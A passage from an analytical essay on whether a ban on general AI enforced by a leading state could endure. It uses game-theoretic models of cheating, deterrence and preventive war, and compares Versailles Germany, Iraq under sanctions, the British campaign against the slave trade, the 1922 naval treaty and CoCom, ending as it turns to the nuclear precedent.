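Expected decline can make a ban fail early if the enforcer needs help. Suppose a third of *q*, the chance of stopping a breakout, comes from allies who supply inspectors and intelligence as part of a continuing bargain. In year four they see that the bargain is about to end, so they stop helping. *q* drops from 0.25 to 0.17, and the ban fails that year.

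### Why a known end need not be fatal

Backward induction depends on everyone knowing the final date and knowing that everyone else knows it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, advises against giving last-period effects much weight, because small changes to the game, such as uncertainty about the date, can remove them. The decline of a technological lead would probably create something closer to a yearly risk of collapse than a known final date. If a government has a discount factor of 0.95 and sees a 20% chance each year that the ban will collapse, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is still well above 0.5.

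Cooperation can survive even with a known final date. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long but finite game can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The main condition, restated in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998), is that the single-round game has more than one equilibrium and that each player prefers one to another. An equilibrium is an outcome that no player can improve on by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual cheating, so the players have nothing to threaten each other with at the end.

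Suppose that after a ban expires, states settle into either a supervised joint project worth 4 to each or a hostile race worth 1, and that no state could gain by leaving either outcome on its own. Let δ be the weight states give to payoffs after the ban. If cheating in the ban's last year leads to the race and compliance leads to the joint project, a cheater gets 5 + δ and a state that holds back gets 3 + 4δ. Holding back is better if δ is at least two-thirds. States may therefore find a ban easier to keep if they agree in advance on what will follow it.

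The same survey has an example with no final date, which is closer to a slowly fading lead. Mutual restraint gives each side 2 and mutual cheating 0, while a lone cheater gets *x* and its victim loses 3. The players' discount factor starts near 1 and gradually falls towards 0.5, at which point all future restraint is worth 2 today. If *x* is 4, cheating gains a player an extra 2 today, no more than future restraint is worth, so players who start out patient enough can sustain restraint. If *x* is 5, the extra gain is 3, so restraint must eventually fail, and players who foresee this cheat from the first round. For a ban that relies on reciprocity, the level at which its long-run value settles may matter more than how fast it declines.

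### A breakout that ends the game

Reciprocity works only if the victim can retaliate. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated encounters do not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

A successful breakout could leave the other members of a ban in the same position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's article to AI, argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any earlier promise. The paper gives a more than 50% chance that a country would gain such an advantage by building superintelligence alone. Many analysts doubt this, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival may not want to rely on those analysts being right.

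To see what this does to the earlier numbers, suppose that the first state to build general AI collects 5 units a year for ever. Restraint brings 3 a year, so the state prefers to break out however much it cares about the future. Now suppose that the others catch it in time with probability *d*, after which everyone races and it gets only 1 a year. It holds back if

5(1 − *d*) + *d* ≤ 3, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

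The discount factor cancels out because patience raises the payoffs from breakout and restraint in the same proportion. Only timely detection can therefore make restraint the better choice.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long timely detection might remain affordable. In the model, two countries agree to pause frontier AI development when one is about six months ahead. There is no outside enforcer, and each country pays for monitoring. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

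The pause freezes both countries' AI capabilities, but they keep adding chips, so a follower that cheated could catch up faster the longer the pause lasted. It would need 12 months at the start, 8.6 after a year of full compliance, and 5.7 after two years. A government that watched only the gap in capability would miss this change. As the time available to catch a cheater shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring, and in the main example the cost exceeds their gains from cooperation after 18.9 months.

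This date depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and it changes greatly with the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, while doubling it means the countries never agree to pause. A two-month delay in restarting brings the date forward to month 10.9, as does computing power that doubles every three months instead of six. Joint safety research that both sides can verify delays it to month 25.5.

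In Gan's model, deterrence also leaves a ban vulnerable to a government that cheats anyway. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated through misjudgement, or because it valued victory more than the model assumes, would succeed 68% of the time. A ban meant to prevent a global catastrophe would presumably need far better odds, which cost more.

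The model treats each review of the pause separately, so it does not show what a country would do in month six if it foresaw the failure in month 18.9. By the reasoning in the worked example, the country would not break out while monitoring still deterred it, but it would have a year to prepare.

### Beliefs about danger

So far the only danger in a breakout has been the enforcer. Suppose instead that nobody is policing the ban, that building general AI safely is worth 10 to a state, and that losing control of it would cost the state 90. If the chance of losing control is *r*, building pays only if

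10(1 − *r*) > 90*r*, which means *r* < 0.1.

A government that puts the risk above 10% does not want to build general AI if nobody else will. One that puts it somewhat lower is also easier to deter. At a risk of 8%, a successful breakout is worth only 2 units on average, and the enforcer can deter an attempt with a *q* of about 0.05. In the worked example, coercion would then last until year ten instead of year five.

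*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on this kind of reasoning. It argues that people who expect countries to defect are imagining a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. With the payoffs above, a government that believed those odds would build general AI, because its expected gain would be 5. The page treats catastrophe as almost certain, and governments that agreed would be close to what Keohane called harmony. It still calls for monitoring, and for military force if necessary, because some governments may not be convinced.

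The comparison changes if a state expects a rival to build. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30%. A state building alone would lose 20 units on average, so it would rather nobody built. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, staying out no longer avoids the danger. The state has a 30% chance of losing 90 and otherwise loses 10 by falling behind, for an average of −34. If it races and there is no catastrophe, it is equally likely to gain or lose 10, which averages zero, but haste makes a catastrophe more likely. If the risk rises to 35%, racing averages −31.5, so the state races. If it rises to 40%, racing averages −36, so the state stays out. The decision now depends on how much danger the state's own entry adds, and hardly at all on the danger that exists anyway.

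*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic about agreements. In its simple model, a state stays in an agreement if, for that state, the added risk of catastrophe outweighs the extra chance of winning it would gain by defecting first. The most stable agreement is then the one that gives the first defector the smallest head start.

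*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the two situations with a model in which two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause for safety, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that each state will pause if the other does once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races. Between these thresholds, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers both thresholds.

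Under the same formulas, a narrower lead makes the laggard more willing to pause but the leader less willing. If the leader is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the laggard joins a mutual pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. At parity, the threshold falls to 1.6 times. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals that are more alike have less time to respond to a breakout, and their agreement ends sooner.

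The results differ because the models treat a pause differently. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, one side still wins after a pause, only more safely, so a state that is far behind expects to lose the careful race too and has more reason to cut corners. An indefinite ban offers no such victory. The game is also played only once, so it cannot represent a state that pauses now and races later. Gan's result is probably the better guide to a ban that has to last, since it follows directly from the time available to respond.

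### What waiting looks like from outside

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) points out that in the standard models of Fearon and of Robert Powell, rising states want peace because it gives their power time to grow. A state that waits out a ban follows the same logic. Monteiro and Debs add that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while weak and rising, so governments do not always have the patience the models assume. Germany between the wars and Iraq in the 1990s are the usual examples of states that waited under restrictions.

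A state that is waiting for the ban to fail complies in the meantime, as a sincere state does, so compliance doesn't help the enforcer tell them apart. Suppose the enforcer starts out thinking a rival is equally likely to be either kind. In the worked example, both kinds comply in years zero to four, so the odds are still even after five years. They change only if the enforcer sees something that the two kinds do at different rates. If 80% of waiting states and 40% of sincere ones would build hardened data centres, which the ban allows, then a state that builds one is twice as likely to be waiting as sincere. An enforcer that suspected every such state would be wrong about a third of them.

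If the waiting state's lawful preparations make *q* fall by a third each year instead of a quarter, coercion fails in year four. Stockpiling chips before the ban begins would have a similar effect.

An innocent rival would face the problem Schelling described of proving something its opponent has no reason to believe. In Fearon's model, a signal is convincing only if an insincere state would not want to send it. Under a ban, a state might dismantle its spare chips or give inspectors access to its most secret sites. A state waiting to break out of the ban would be reluctant to do either, because it would be giving up that chance. A sincere state might refuse too, if it feared that inspectors would pass its military secrets to the enforcer.

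### Why the enforcer may strike early

The enforcer can make the same calculation, and its position worsens each year it waits. Fearon described this as a commitment problem. A rising state and a declining one would both be better off with a deal than with a war, but the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it is strong. The declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. For the enforcer, that would be a peace in which its rivals decide whether to build general AI.

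Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several apparently different causes of war to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In a simple version, war destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the two states are disputing, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by *D* before they next bargain. If both care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

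*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose the enforcer's chance of winning a fight equals *q* in the worked example, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in the first year. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, an immediate strike leaves the enforcer with 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of them on average. If it waits, the rival can demand the 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 it would then expect to win by fighting, which leaves the enforcer with 0.64, so the enforcer strikes. If war destroys a fifth, striking is worth 0.64 and waiting 0.68, so the enforcer waits.

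In the first year of this example, the enforcer gains from war if it destroys less than about 17% of the benefits. Between years four and five, when the enforcer's chances fall by only six percentage points, the limit is about 6%. The enforcer is therefore most tempted to strike at the beginning, when its lead is largest and shrinking fastest. A slower decline gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain.

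The condition can never hold if war destroys half the benefits or more, which rules out a deliberate nuclear war. Covert sabotage, such as a cyberattack on a data centre, might destroy very little, and narrow tools that make such attacks cheaper and more precise would also make preventive force more tempting. But the enforcer would have to account for the risk that the rival retaliates and the conflict grows, which could easily outweigh the small direct damage.

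Powell adds that a state may fight because deterring a threat forever costs more than removing it. If policing the ban costs 1 unit a year and the enforcer's discount factor is 0.9, policing forever has a present cost of 10 units, so a strike that cost 7 and permanently ended the threat would be cheaper. But a strike on a few data centres would leave the rival's engineers and knowledge intact, and the enforcer might soon have to pay for policing again on top of the strike.

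It is unclear how likely governments are to reason this way about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but suggests that policymakers may dismiss advanced AI as science fiction. They would be less likely to dismiss it under a ban, since governments usually ban only things they consider real. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war only if its adversaries do not understand the stakes, do not know about the project, or believe that they can win. A state planning to break a ban could hardly count on its rivals not understanding the stakes, so it would have to rely on secrecy or on rivals who were ready to race too.

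In Fearon's model, however, a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. A rival under the ban could accept limits on its chips for the same reason, though it would want something in return, since an unopposed enforcer might exploit its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could promise not to abuse a decisive advantage, and finds this hard if adversaries are sure that the United States would gain one and use it against them. If they are uncertain, even partial reassurance might keep them from starting a war.

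### Long horizons and hard bargaining

A government that cares about the distant future is easier to hold to an agreement, but it may take longer to reach one. In Fearon's 1998 article, states first have to choose among several possible deals and then enforce the one they choose. If they expect the deal to last, small differences in its terms are worth a lot, so each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. States negotiating a ban might argue over how many chips each country may keep or who runs the inspections.

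In one version of the model, two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in without knowing how much the other suffers from having no deal. The expected delay is about 1.08 divided by the annual discount rate, or nearly 11 years at 10% and more than 5 years at 20%. If Turchin's guess of a one-year advantage is right, the enforcer's lead would be gone long before the states agreed. But in another of Fearon's examples, where the better deal is worth only 20% more, states with a 10% discount rate settle within a year about 63% of the time. States that can offer compromises may settle even faster.

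Fearon also found that states agree sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, because haggling uses up the benefit. A ban that everyone expected to work for only a few years might therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. But his model does not include changes in bargaining power, and a rival that gets stronger each year has an extra reason to stall. If governments believe nobody will be able to enforce the result, Fearon expects them to sign something vague or not to bargain at all.

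Patience can also make a preventive strike more likely. The political scientist Dustin Tingley found that the more an actor about to lose bargaining strength values the future, the more reason it has to choose a costly conflict. In the example where war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the enforcer strikes in the first year only if its discount factor is above about 0.78, assuming that the rival would otherwise concede everything for that year. An enforcer with a discount factor of 0.6 is patient enough for reciprocity, which needed 0.5, but would rather accept that year's concessions than fight. At 0.9, reciprocity is easier to sustain, but the enforcer also has a reason to attack while it can still win.

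## Historical cases: prohibitions imposed by a stronger power

Germany after the First World War and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 both came close to waiting out the limits that stronger powers had put on their weapons. But the prohibition on the Atlantic slave trade, which Britain enforced with its navy, outlasted British supremacy. To explain the difference, this section compares who enforced each prohibition, what the restricted states wanted, what happened as enforcement weakened, and what survived. For contrast, it also covers the naval limits that five powers agreed to in 1922 and the Western embargo on selling advanced technology to communist states, neither of which had a dominant enforcer.

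### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers, dissolved its General Staff, and forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines, chemical weapons or an air force. These limits had no end date. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) describes an inspection system that was remarkably intrusive for its time. Allied officers could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at German expense, and by 1927 they had made 33,381 visits.

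The system did disarm Germany. By the spring of 1922 the Germans had destroyed almost 6 million rifles and carbines, more than 100,000 machine guns and over 13,000 aircraft. They did much of this after the Allies threatened in 1921 to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. The occupation itself achieved less than the threat had. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923, the Germans turned to passive resistance and inspections stopped for almost two years.

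No German government accepted the limits as fair. The German delegation told the Allies in 1919 that it could agree to them only if Germany joined the League of Nations, the other members disarmed within two years, and no foreigners supervised the process. The Allies refused to negotiate. Yet they had written into the treaty that German disarmament would make a general limitation of armaments possible. Germany had also agreed to stop fighting on the basis of President Wilson's Fourteen Points, and *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) notes that the point on armaments implied that everyone would disarm. The victors never disarmed. An enforcer that exempted itself from a ban on general AI would give its rivals the same grievance.

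Germany began rearming secretly long before Hitler came to power. In the 1920s the German army trained pilots, and later tank crews, at bases in the Soviet Union, while a front company in the Netherlands kept German submarine designers in practice by working for foreign navies. Other preparations were legal. The Allies had dropped a French proposal to control German military spending, and Germany took advantage, Tanner writes, by investing heavily in military research. The army also trained many of its 100,000 men to lead larger units than they commanded.

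The Allies were still far stronger than Germany when they gave up inspecting it, but they were divided. The United States never ratified the Treaty of Versailles. France saw inspection as a way to contain Germany indefinitely, while Britain wanted Germany back in normal diplomacy. In 1923 the Allies changed the inspectors' voting rule from majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto and slowed the work considerably. They had already stopped most control of aircraft. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, the air commission closed in March 1922, leaving a smaller committee, and the naval commission closed in 1924.

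A general inspection in the mid-1920s, with more than 2,000 site visits, found that Germany had complied with 95% of the terms. The Allies considered the remaining violations serious enough to delay their withdrawal from the Rhineland. But after Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925, they were reluctant to insist on full compliance. Brigadier Morgan, a British member of the commission, later claimed that the Allies had withdrawn the commission despite known violations to secure the Locarno treaties. The inspectors left on 31 January 1927. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Marshal Foch had certified full German compliance, and added, "That is not true." In the magazine's view, the Allies had settled for a Germany too weak to attack France.

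The League of Nations kept a right to investigate but never used it in Germany. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Three months later Britain, one of the enforcers, helped end the naval limits by signing an agreement that let Germany build a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and met no resistance, which ended what remained of the prohibition.

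This case matters for a ban on general AI in two ways. First, the Allies lost the will to enforce the treaty years before they lost the ability, whereas people who discuss a fading lead tend to assume that ability will go first. Second, Germany could wait out enforcement without one patient government planning it. The German governments of the 1920s mostly wanted to revise the treaty by negotiation, but they tolerated limited secret work, which left trained men, designs and factories to a successor with much worse aims.

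### Imposed limits that lasted longer

Tanner thinks coercion prevents such arrangements from becoming lasting agreements, but some of the later cases in the same volume stayed in force for decades. Finland lived under the military limits of its 1947 peace treaty until 1990, though it reinterpreted some of them to buy missiles and other banned equipment. Austria kept similar limits until the end of the Cold War. West Germany accepted controls on its arms production from 1954, the last of which ended in 1986.

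Finland and Austria support the pessimistic view, since both dropped their arms limits as Soviet power collapsed. West Germany is more encouraging because it would have lost a good deal by breaking the controls. It had accepted them as part of joining a Western alliance that protected it and gave back much of its sovereignty. Japan's constitution, drafted under American occupation, renounces war, although its peace treaty set no arms limits. Many Japanese voters came to value the clause renouncing war for its own sake, and Japan has never repealed it, though it has built up substantial armed forces.

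### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the United States and its allies had the UN Security Council order Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 km. Sanctions, including an embargo on Iraqi oil, would stay in place until it complied. Much of what outsiders know about Iraq's response comes from a report that the CIA (2004) published under the name of Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector who led the later part of the weapons search after the 2003 invasion.

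Saddam Hussein at first tried to hide his weapons. Inspectors caught Iraq cheating in the summer of 1991, while a large foreign army was still in the region, and the Security Council responded with a tougher resolution but no force. Duelfer thought this taught Saddam how much he could get away with. But Saddam wanted an end to sanctions more than anything except his own survival, and that summer he decided to get rid of the existing stocks, which Duelfer called "a tactical retreat". Iraq kept its experts and some equipment that could pass as civilian, and did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

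*Regime Strategic Intent*, the section of Duelfer's report on Saddam's aims, concludes that he intended to rebuild Iraq's WMD capability once sanctions ended and the economy recovered, mainly because he feared Iran. In the meantime, building the missiles it was still allowed kept Iraq's engineers employed and its factories running. Duelfer's investigators thought this put Iraq in a position for a breakout. Work on permitted narrow AI tools could likewise keep engineers and facilities ready in a state that hoped to build general AI.

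The evidence for this intention is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The investigators found no written plan and relied largely on subordinates' accounts of what they had understood Saddam to want. Many of these subordinates were prisoners who feared prosecution, and Saddam was trying to shape his legacy. The Independent quoted Duelfer as calling the evidence "fragmentary and circumstantial". UN officials raised a different objection in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*. The Security Council had decided that open-ended monitoring would follow disarmament and that it would lift sanctions only on civilian goods, so Saddam would still have been constrained.

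They were right about the rules, but by then the rules were barely enforced. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before a short American and British bombing campaign, and did not return for four years. Iraq's income from evading sanctions was growing fast. Duelfer put its disposable revenue at about $250 million in 1996 and $2.76 billion in 2001. Saddam sold oil below the market price to foreigners who might help him, and encouraged France and Russia to compete for his favour. Members of the Security Council broke its resolutions. Iraq imported 380 rocket engines with no trouble, and by 2000 or 2001 it was close to escaping sanctions altogether.

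The American military lead over other countries had, if anything, grown since 1991. Enforcement weakened because it depended on many governments that had different interests and were tired of its toll, including the suffering of Iraqi civilians. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed the trend almost by accident. The United States massed an army around Iraq, and Saddam let the inspectors back in. They carried out 700 inspections and found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Duelfer doubted that anyone could have kept such an army in place for long. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

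The invaders were looking for stocks that Iraq no longer had. Saddam was partly responsible for the mistake, since Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present and he had stayed vague about what remained, to deter Iran. This is a harder version of the problem that Schelling described, because Saddam needed to convince the United States that he was disarmed and Iran that he might not be. A government under a ban on general AI could also want to keep a neighbour unsure of its capabilities, and an enforcer with superior surveillance might still draw the wrong conclusion.

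The prohibition survived in Iraq, but only after the leaders who wanted the banned weapons were removed by war and replaced by a government that did not want them. Iraq joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2009, and the Security Council lifted most of its special restrictions on the country the following year.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, when British ships carried about half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow, but most did not, and Britain spent the next sixty years trying to bribe, persuade and force them to do the same.

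In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Ships, diplomacy and legal work accounted for only about 0.05% of national income. Nearly all the rest of the cost came from giving up the slave trade and slave labour while competitors kept them, and Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15% by 1850. An enforcer of a ban on general AI might likewise spend little on policing compared with the value of the technology it gave up.

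Even a sacrifice this large did not convince other governments that Britain was sincere about ending the slave trade. French and American critics suspected that its patrols were a cover for controlling the seas. In 1831, France agreed to let the Royal Navy search its ships, but popular anger forced it to suspend the agreement in 1845. The United States refused searches until 1862. Slavers flew the flags of countries whose ships the patrols could not search, often the American flag.

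Britain had some success against the slave trade at sea. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that naval patrols took up over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Britain's treaties also set up international courts to try captured ships. *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez, 2008) counts more than 600 cases between 1817 and 1871, in which the courts freed almost 80,000 people. But traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, and in the late 1840s the trade was nearly as large as it had ever been.

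The breakthrough came when Britain attacked demand. Brazil, the largest remaining market, had agreed in 1826 to end the trade but had done little about it. When Brazil announced in 1845 that it would withdraw from the treaty, Parliament authorised the navy to search Brazilian ships without permission. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and raided depots on shore. Kaufmann and Pape call this a short undeclared war. Within months Brazil passed a law against the trade, and this time enforced it. Cuba, the last big importer, followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

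Britain could force Brazil to end its slave trade because Brazil was weak. It also coerced Portugal, but it backed down when the United States objected to searches of American ships in 1841 and again in 1858. A ban on general AI would be harder to enforce, because the states most able to build general AI are also the most able to resist.

British voters supported the campaign through four decades of meagre results, which Kaufmann and Pape attribute to domestic politics. The most committed abolitionists were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption for which God would punish the nation. They were never a majority, but elections were close enough that both main parties needed their votes. In 1850 Parliament rejected a motion to withdraw the African squadron. Keohane worried that voters would tire of paying for leadership,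 but a minority whose votes both parties need can keep a policy in place even if most voters do. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most expensive case of its kind they could find, so it shows that such support can last, but not that it usually will.

Britain's naval supremacy lasted until roughly the First World War, so the prohibition had several decades to become established. By then, the Atlantic slave trade had no legal customers, because the United States had abolished slavery in 1865, Cuba in 1886 and Brazil in 1888. A weaker British navy made no difference, because no government in the Americas wanted to restart the trade.

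### How a coerced rule becomes a shared norm

Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, studied how bans on piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and other activities spread around the world. He found that states create such bans for two main reasons. The first is practical, since no country can stop cross-border crime alone. The second is moral or emotional, and includes religious belief, compassion, fear and prejudice.

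*Nadelman* (2008), a reader's summary of the article, quotes its account of how most of these prohibitions develop:

1. Most societies consider the activity legitimate, and governments often take part in it.
2. Religious groups, lawyers and other campaigners persuade people that it is evil, and governments find it harder to be openly involved.
3. Supporters press every state to make it a crime and to sign international agreements.
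4. Much of the world has laws against it, with police to enforce them and international institutions to coordinate the work.
5. In some cases, the activity becomes rare and survives only in obscure places.

British force helped push Brazil and Cuba from the third stage into the fourth. After that, their own officials enforced the ban, and anyone who wanted to revive the trade would have had to change domestic law despite growing opposition to slavery itself. Decades of negotiation had also changed what governments were willing to defend. By 1900 it would have been a disgrace for a government to protect its slave traders openly, as it could in 1807. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing international consensus, particularly from the mid-1840s, that slavery was a "crime against humanity".

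The Versailles limits never went through the second stage. Few people in Germany or elsewhere thought it was wrong for a country to have an air force, and the Allies had their own. Britain, by contrast, had given up its own slave trade before it attacked anyone else's, and most Britons already considered slavery immoral. A state that used superior narrow tools to impose a ban on general AI tomorrow would skip to the fourth stage. People might still come to accept the rule later, but campaigners would have to persuade those in the restricted countries while a foreign power was policing them. Kaufmann and Pape found that British pressure made persuasion harder for French abolitionists, who had to distance themselves from Britain.

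Nadelmann also argues that conviction and money are not enough for a prohibition to reach the fifth stage. That depends largely on how easily the activity can be policed, which technology can change. Nearly every government bans drug trafficking, yet it flourishes because drugs are easy to hide and many people want them. Slavery was easier to police because slave ships were large and had to cross an ocean, and plantations could not easily hide thousands of workers once a government decided to look. General AI is closer to slavery in this respect for as long as it needs huge data centres. If better algorithms let people build it on ordinary computers, a ban would be more like the one on drugs, even if almost everyone agreed with it.

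A norm against general AI would also have to rest mostly on fear. People could see what slavery did to its victims, but general AI would harm nobody until someone built it, and it might cure diseases before it harmed anyone. Fear can sustain a prohibition, as Nadelmann's list of motives suggests, but it may fade if nothing goes wrong.

### Naval limits among near-equals

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit their fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The treaty had no outside enforcer, and each country complied mainly because the others did. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so a cheater would have gained little before its rivals responded.

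The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships held fairly well. The states competed by building cruisers instead, since the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number until a second agreement did so in 1930. Italy also understated the weight of some of its ships. Meanwhile, the states kept improving their aircraft, which by the Second World War could sink battleships.

The treaty would run until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it with two years' notice. Japanese naval officers had always resented the lower ratio, and after Japan's conquest of Manchuria the government sided with them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, walked out of the talks on a replacement in January 1936, and was free to build from 1937. It had spent the notice period designing the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built, and laid down the first in November 1937.

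Japan prepared to break out while the treaty was still in force, as the models in the previous section would predict. But the members did not all start cheating in 1922, even though they knew the treaty might end in 1936. That is mild evidence against the strict version of backward induction, though the members may have expected to renew the treaty. The notice period also gave Britain and the United States two years' warning, whereas Germany's secret work in the 1920s gave the Allies no such warning. Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in 1936, but it had so many escape clauses that it hardly restrained anyone once the race resumed.

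### An embargo held together by a shared threat

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal group through which the United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. It began work in 1950 and eventually included most NATO members, Japan and Australia. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, and all its members had to agree on what to restrict.

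The restricted states never agreed to the embargo, so it depended on the suppliers holding together. They quarrelled often, since the Americans usually wanted longer lists of restricted goods than the Europeans, who had more trade to lose. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules for China, and others soon did too. In the early 1980s a Japanese company and a Norwegian one secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. Even so, the embargo lasted more than forty years, continuing well after Western Europe and Japan had recovered from the war and needed much less from the United States.

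The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. American technology was as strong as ever, but the shared enemy had gone. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, kept much of the system of lists and licences and admitted Russia, but its members cannot veto one another's sales. Denying rivals the chips for general AI would need similar unity among suppliers, and could fail in the same way if they lost their common purpose.

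### What the comparison can support

| Case | Who enforced it | What the restricted states wanted | As enforcement weakened | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–36 | The Allies, chiefly France and Britain | Equal status and a full army | Secret work, then open rearmament | Nothing |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | The UN Security Council, chiefly the United States | An end to sanctions, and probably weapons later | Smuggling, no inspectors, then invasion | The ban, under a new government |
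| Slave trade, 1807–67 | Britain | Cheap labour, until they gave up the trade and later slavery | No government restarted the trade | A worldwide norm |
| Naval limits, 1922–36 | Each member, by threatening to build | Japan wanted a larger fleet | Japan gave notice and left | Very little |
| CoCom, 1950–94 | The United States and its allies | Western technology | Members dissolved it when the threat had gone | Lists and licences, with no veto |

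Enforcement in Germany, in Iraq before September 2001 and in CoCom's last years weakened while the enforcers were still much stronger than the states they were restricting, because the enforcers had quarrelled, found other priorities or stopped seeing the danger. An enforcer's technological lead may therefore be a poor guide to how long its ban will last. Even a permanent lead would not have saved these prohibitions by itself. An enforcer that worried only about rivals catching up could miss the more common cause of failure, which is weakening commitment among the enforcers themselves.

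The restricted states' own aims seem to have mattered more. The ban on the slave trade survived because its former customers gave up slavery, and Iraq's restrictions became unnecessary once it had a government that did not want the weapons. Germany and Japan still wanted what the rules denied them and took it when they could. This fits Keohane's theory that regimes help states pursue interests they already have, but these cases also show that force can sometimes change those interests. Britain changed Brazil's with a few weeks of violence and very lucky timing, while the Allies' treatment of Germany probably made German resentment worse. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes, even from the British campaign, that states should use force sparingly.

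Five cases cannot establish any of this firmly. They are famous and were picked because they illustrate the problem, so a different set might support different conclusions. Each also has more than one plausible explanation. Germany, for example, might have stayed within the treaty, or negotiated its way out peacefully, if the Depression had not helped bring Hitler to power. None of these prohibitions failed simply because a rival's technology overtook the enforcer's, so they provide little evidence of how states would behave in the situation that Turchin's plan would create.

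The enforcers in these cases could also recover from their failures. Slavers carried some two million people across the Atlantic during forty years of British patrols, but Britain kept patrolling and eventually suppressed the trade. The Allies let Germany rearm and then defeated it in a war that killed tens of millions of people. General AI might give its owner the power to stop all future enforcement, which no slave ship or battleship did, so a single failure could end the ban permanently.

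## The nuclear record: from American monopoly to a shared regime

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a ban on general AI, and the best studied. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949 and failed to turn that lead into international control. By the time governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, five states had tested nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them during the 1970s, but today only nine do.

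The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, so its strongest backers were protecting a privilege. By contrast, the enforcers of a ban on general AI would have to give it up themselves, unless they claimed an exemption.

### The monopoly years

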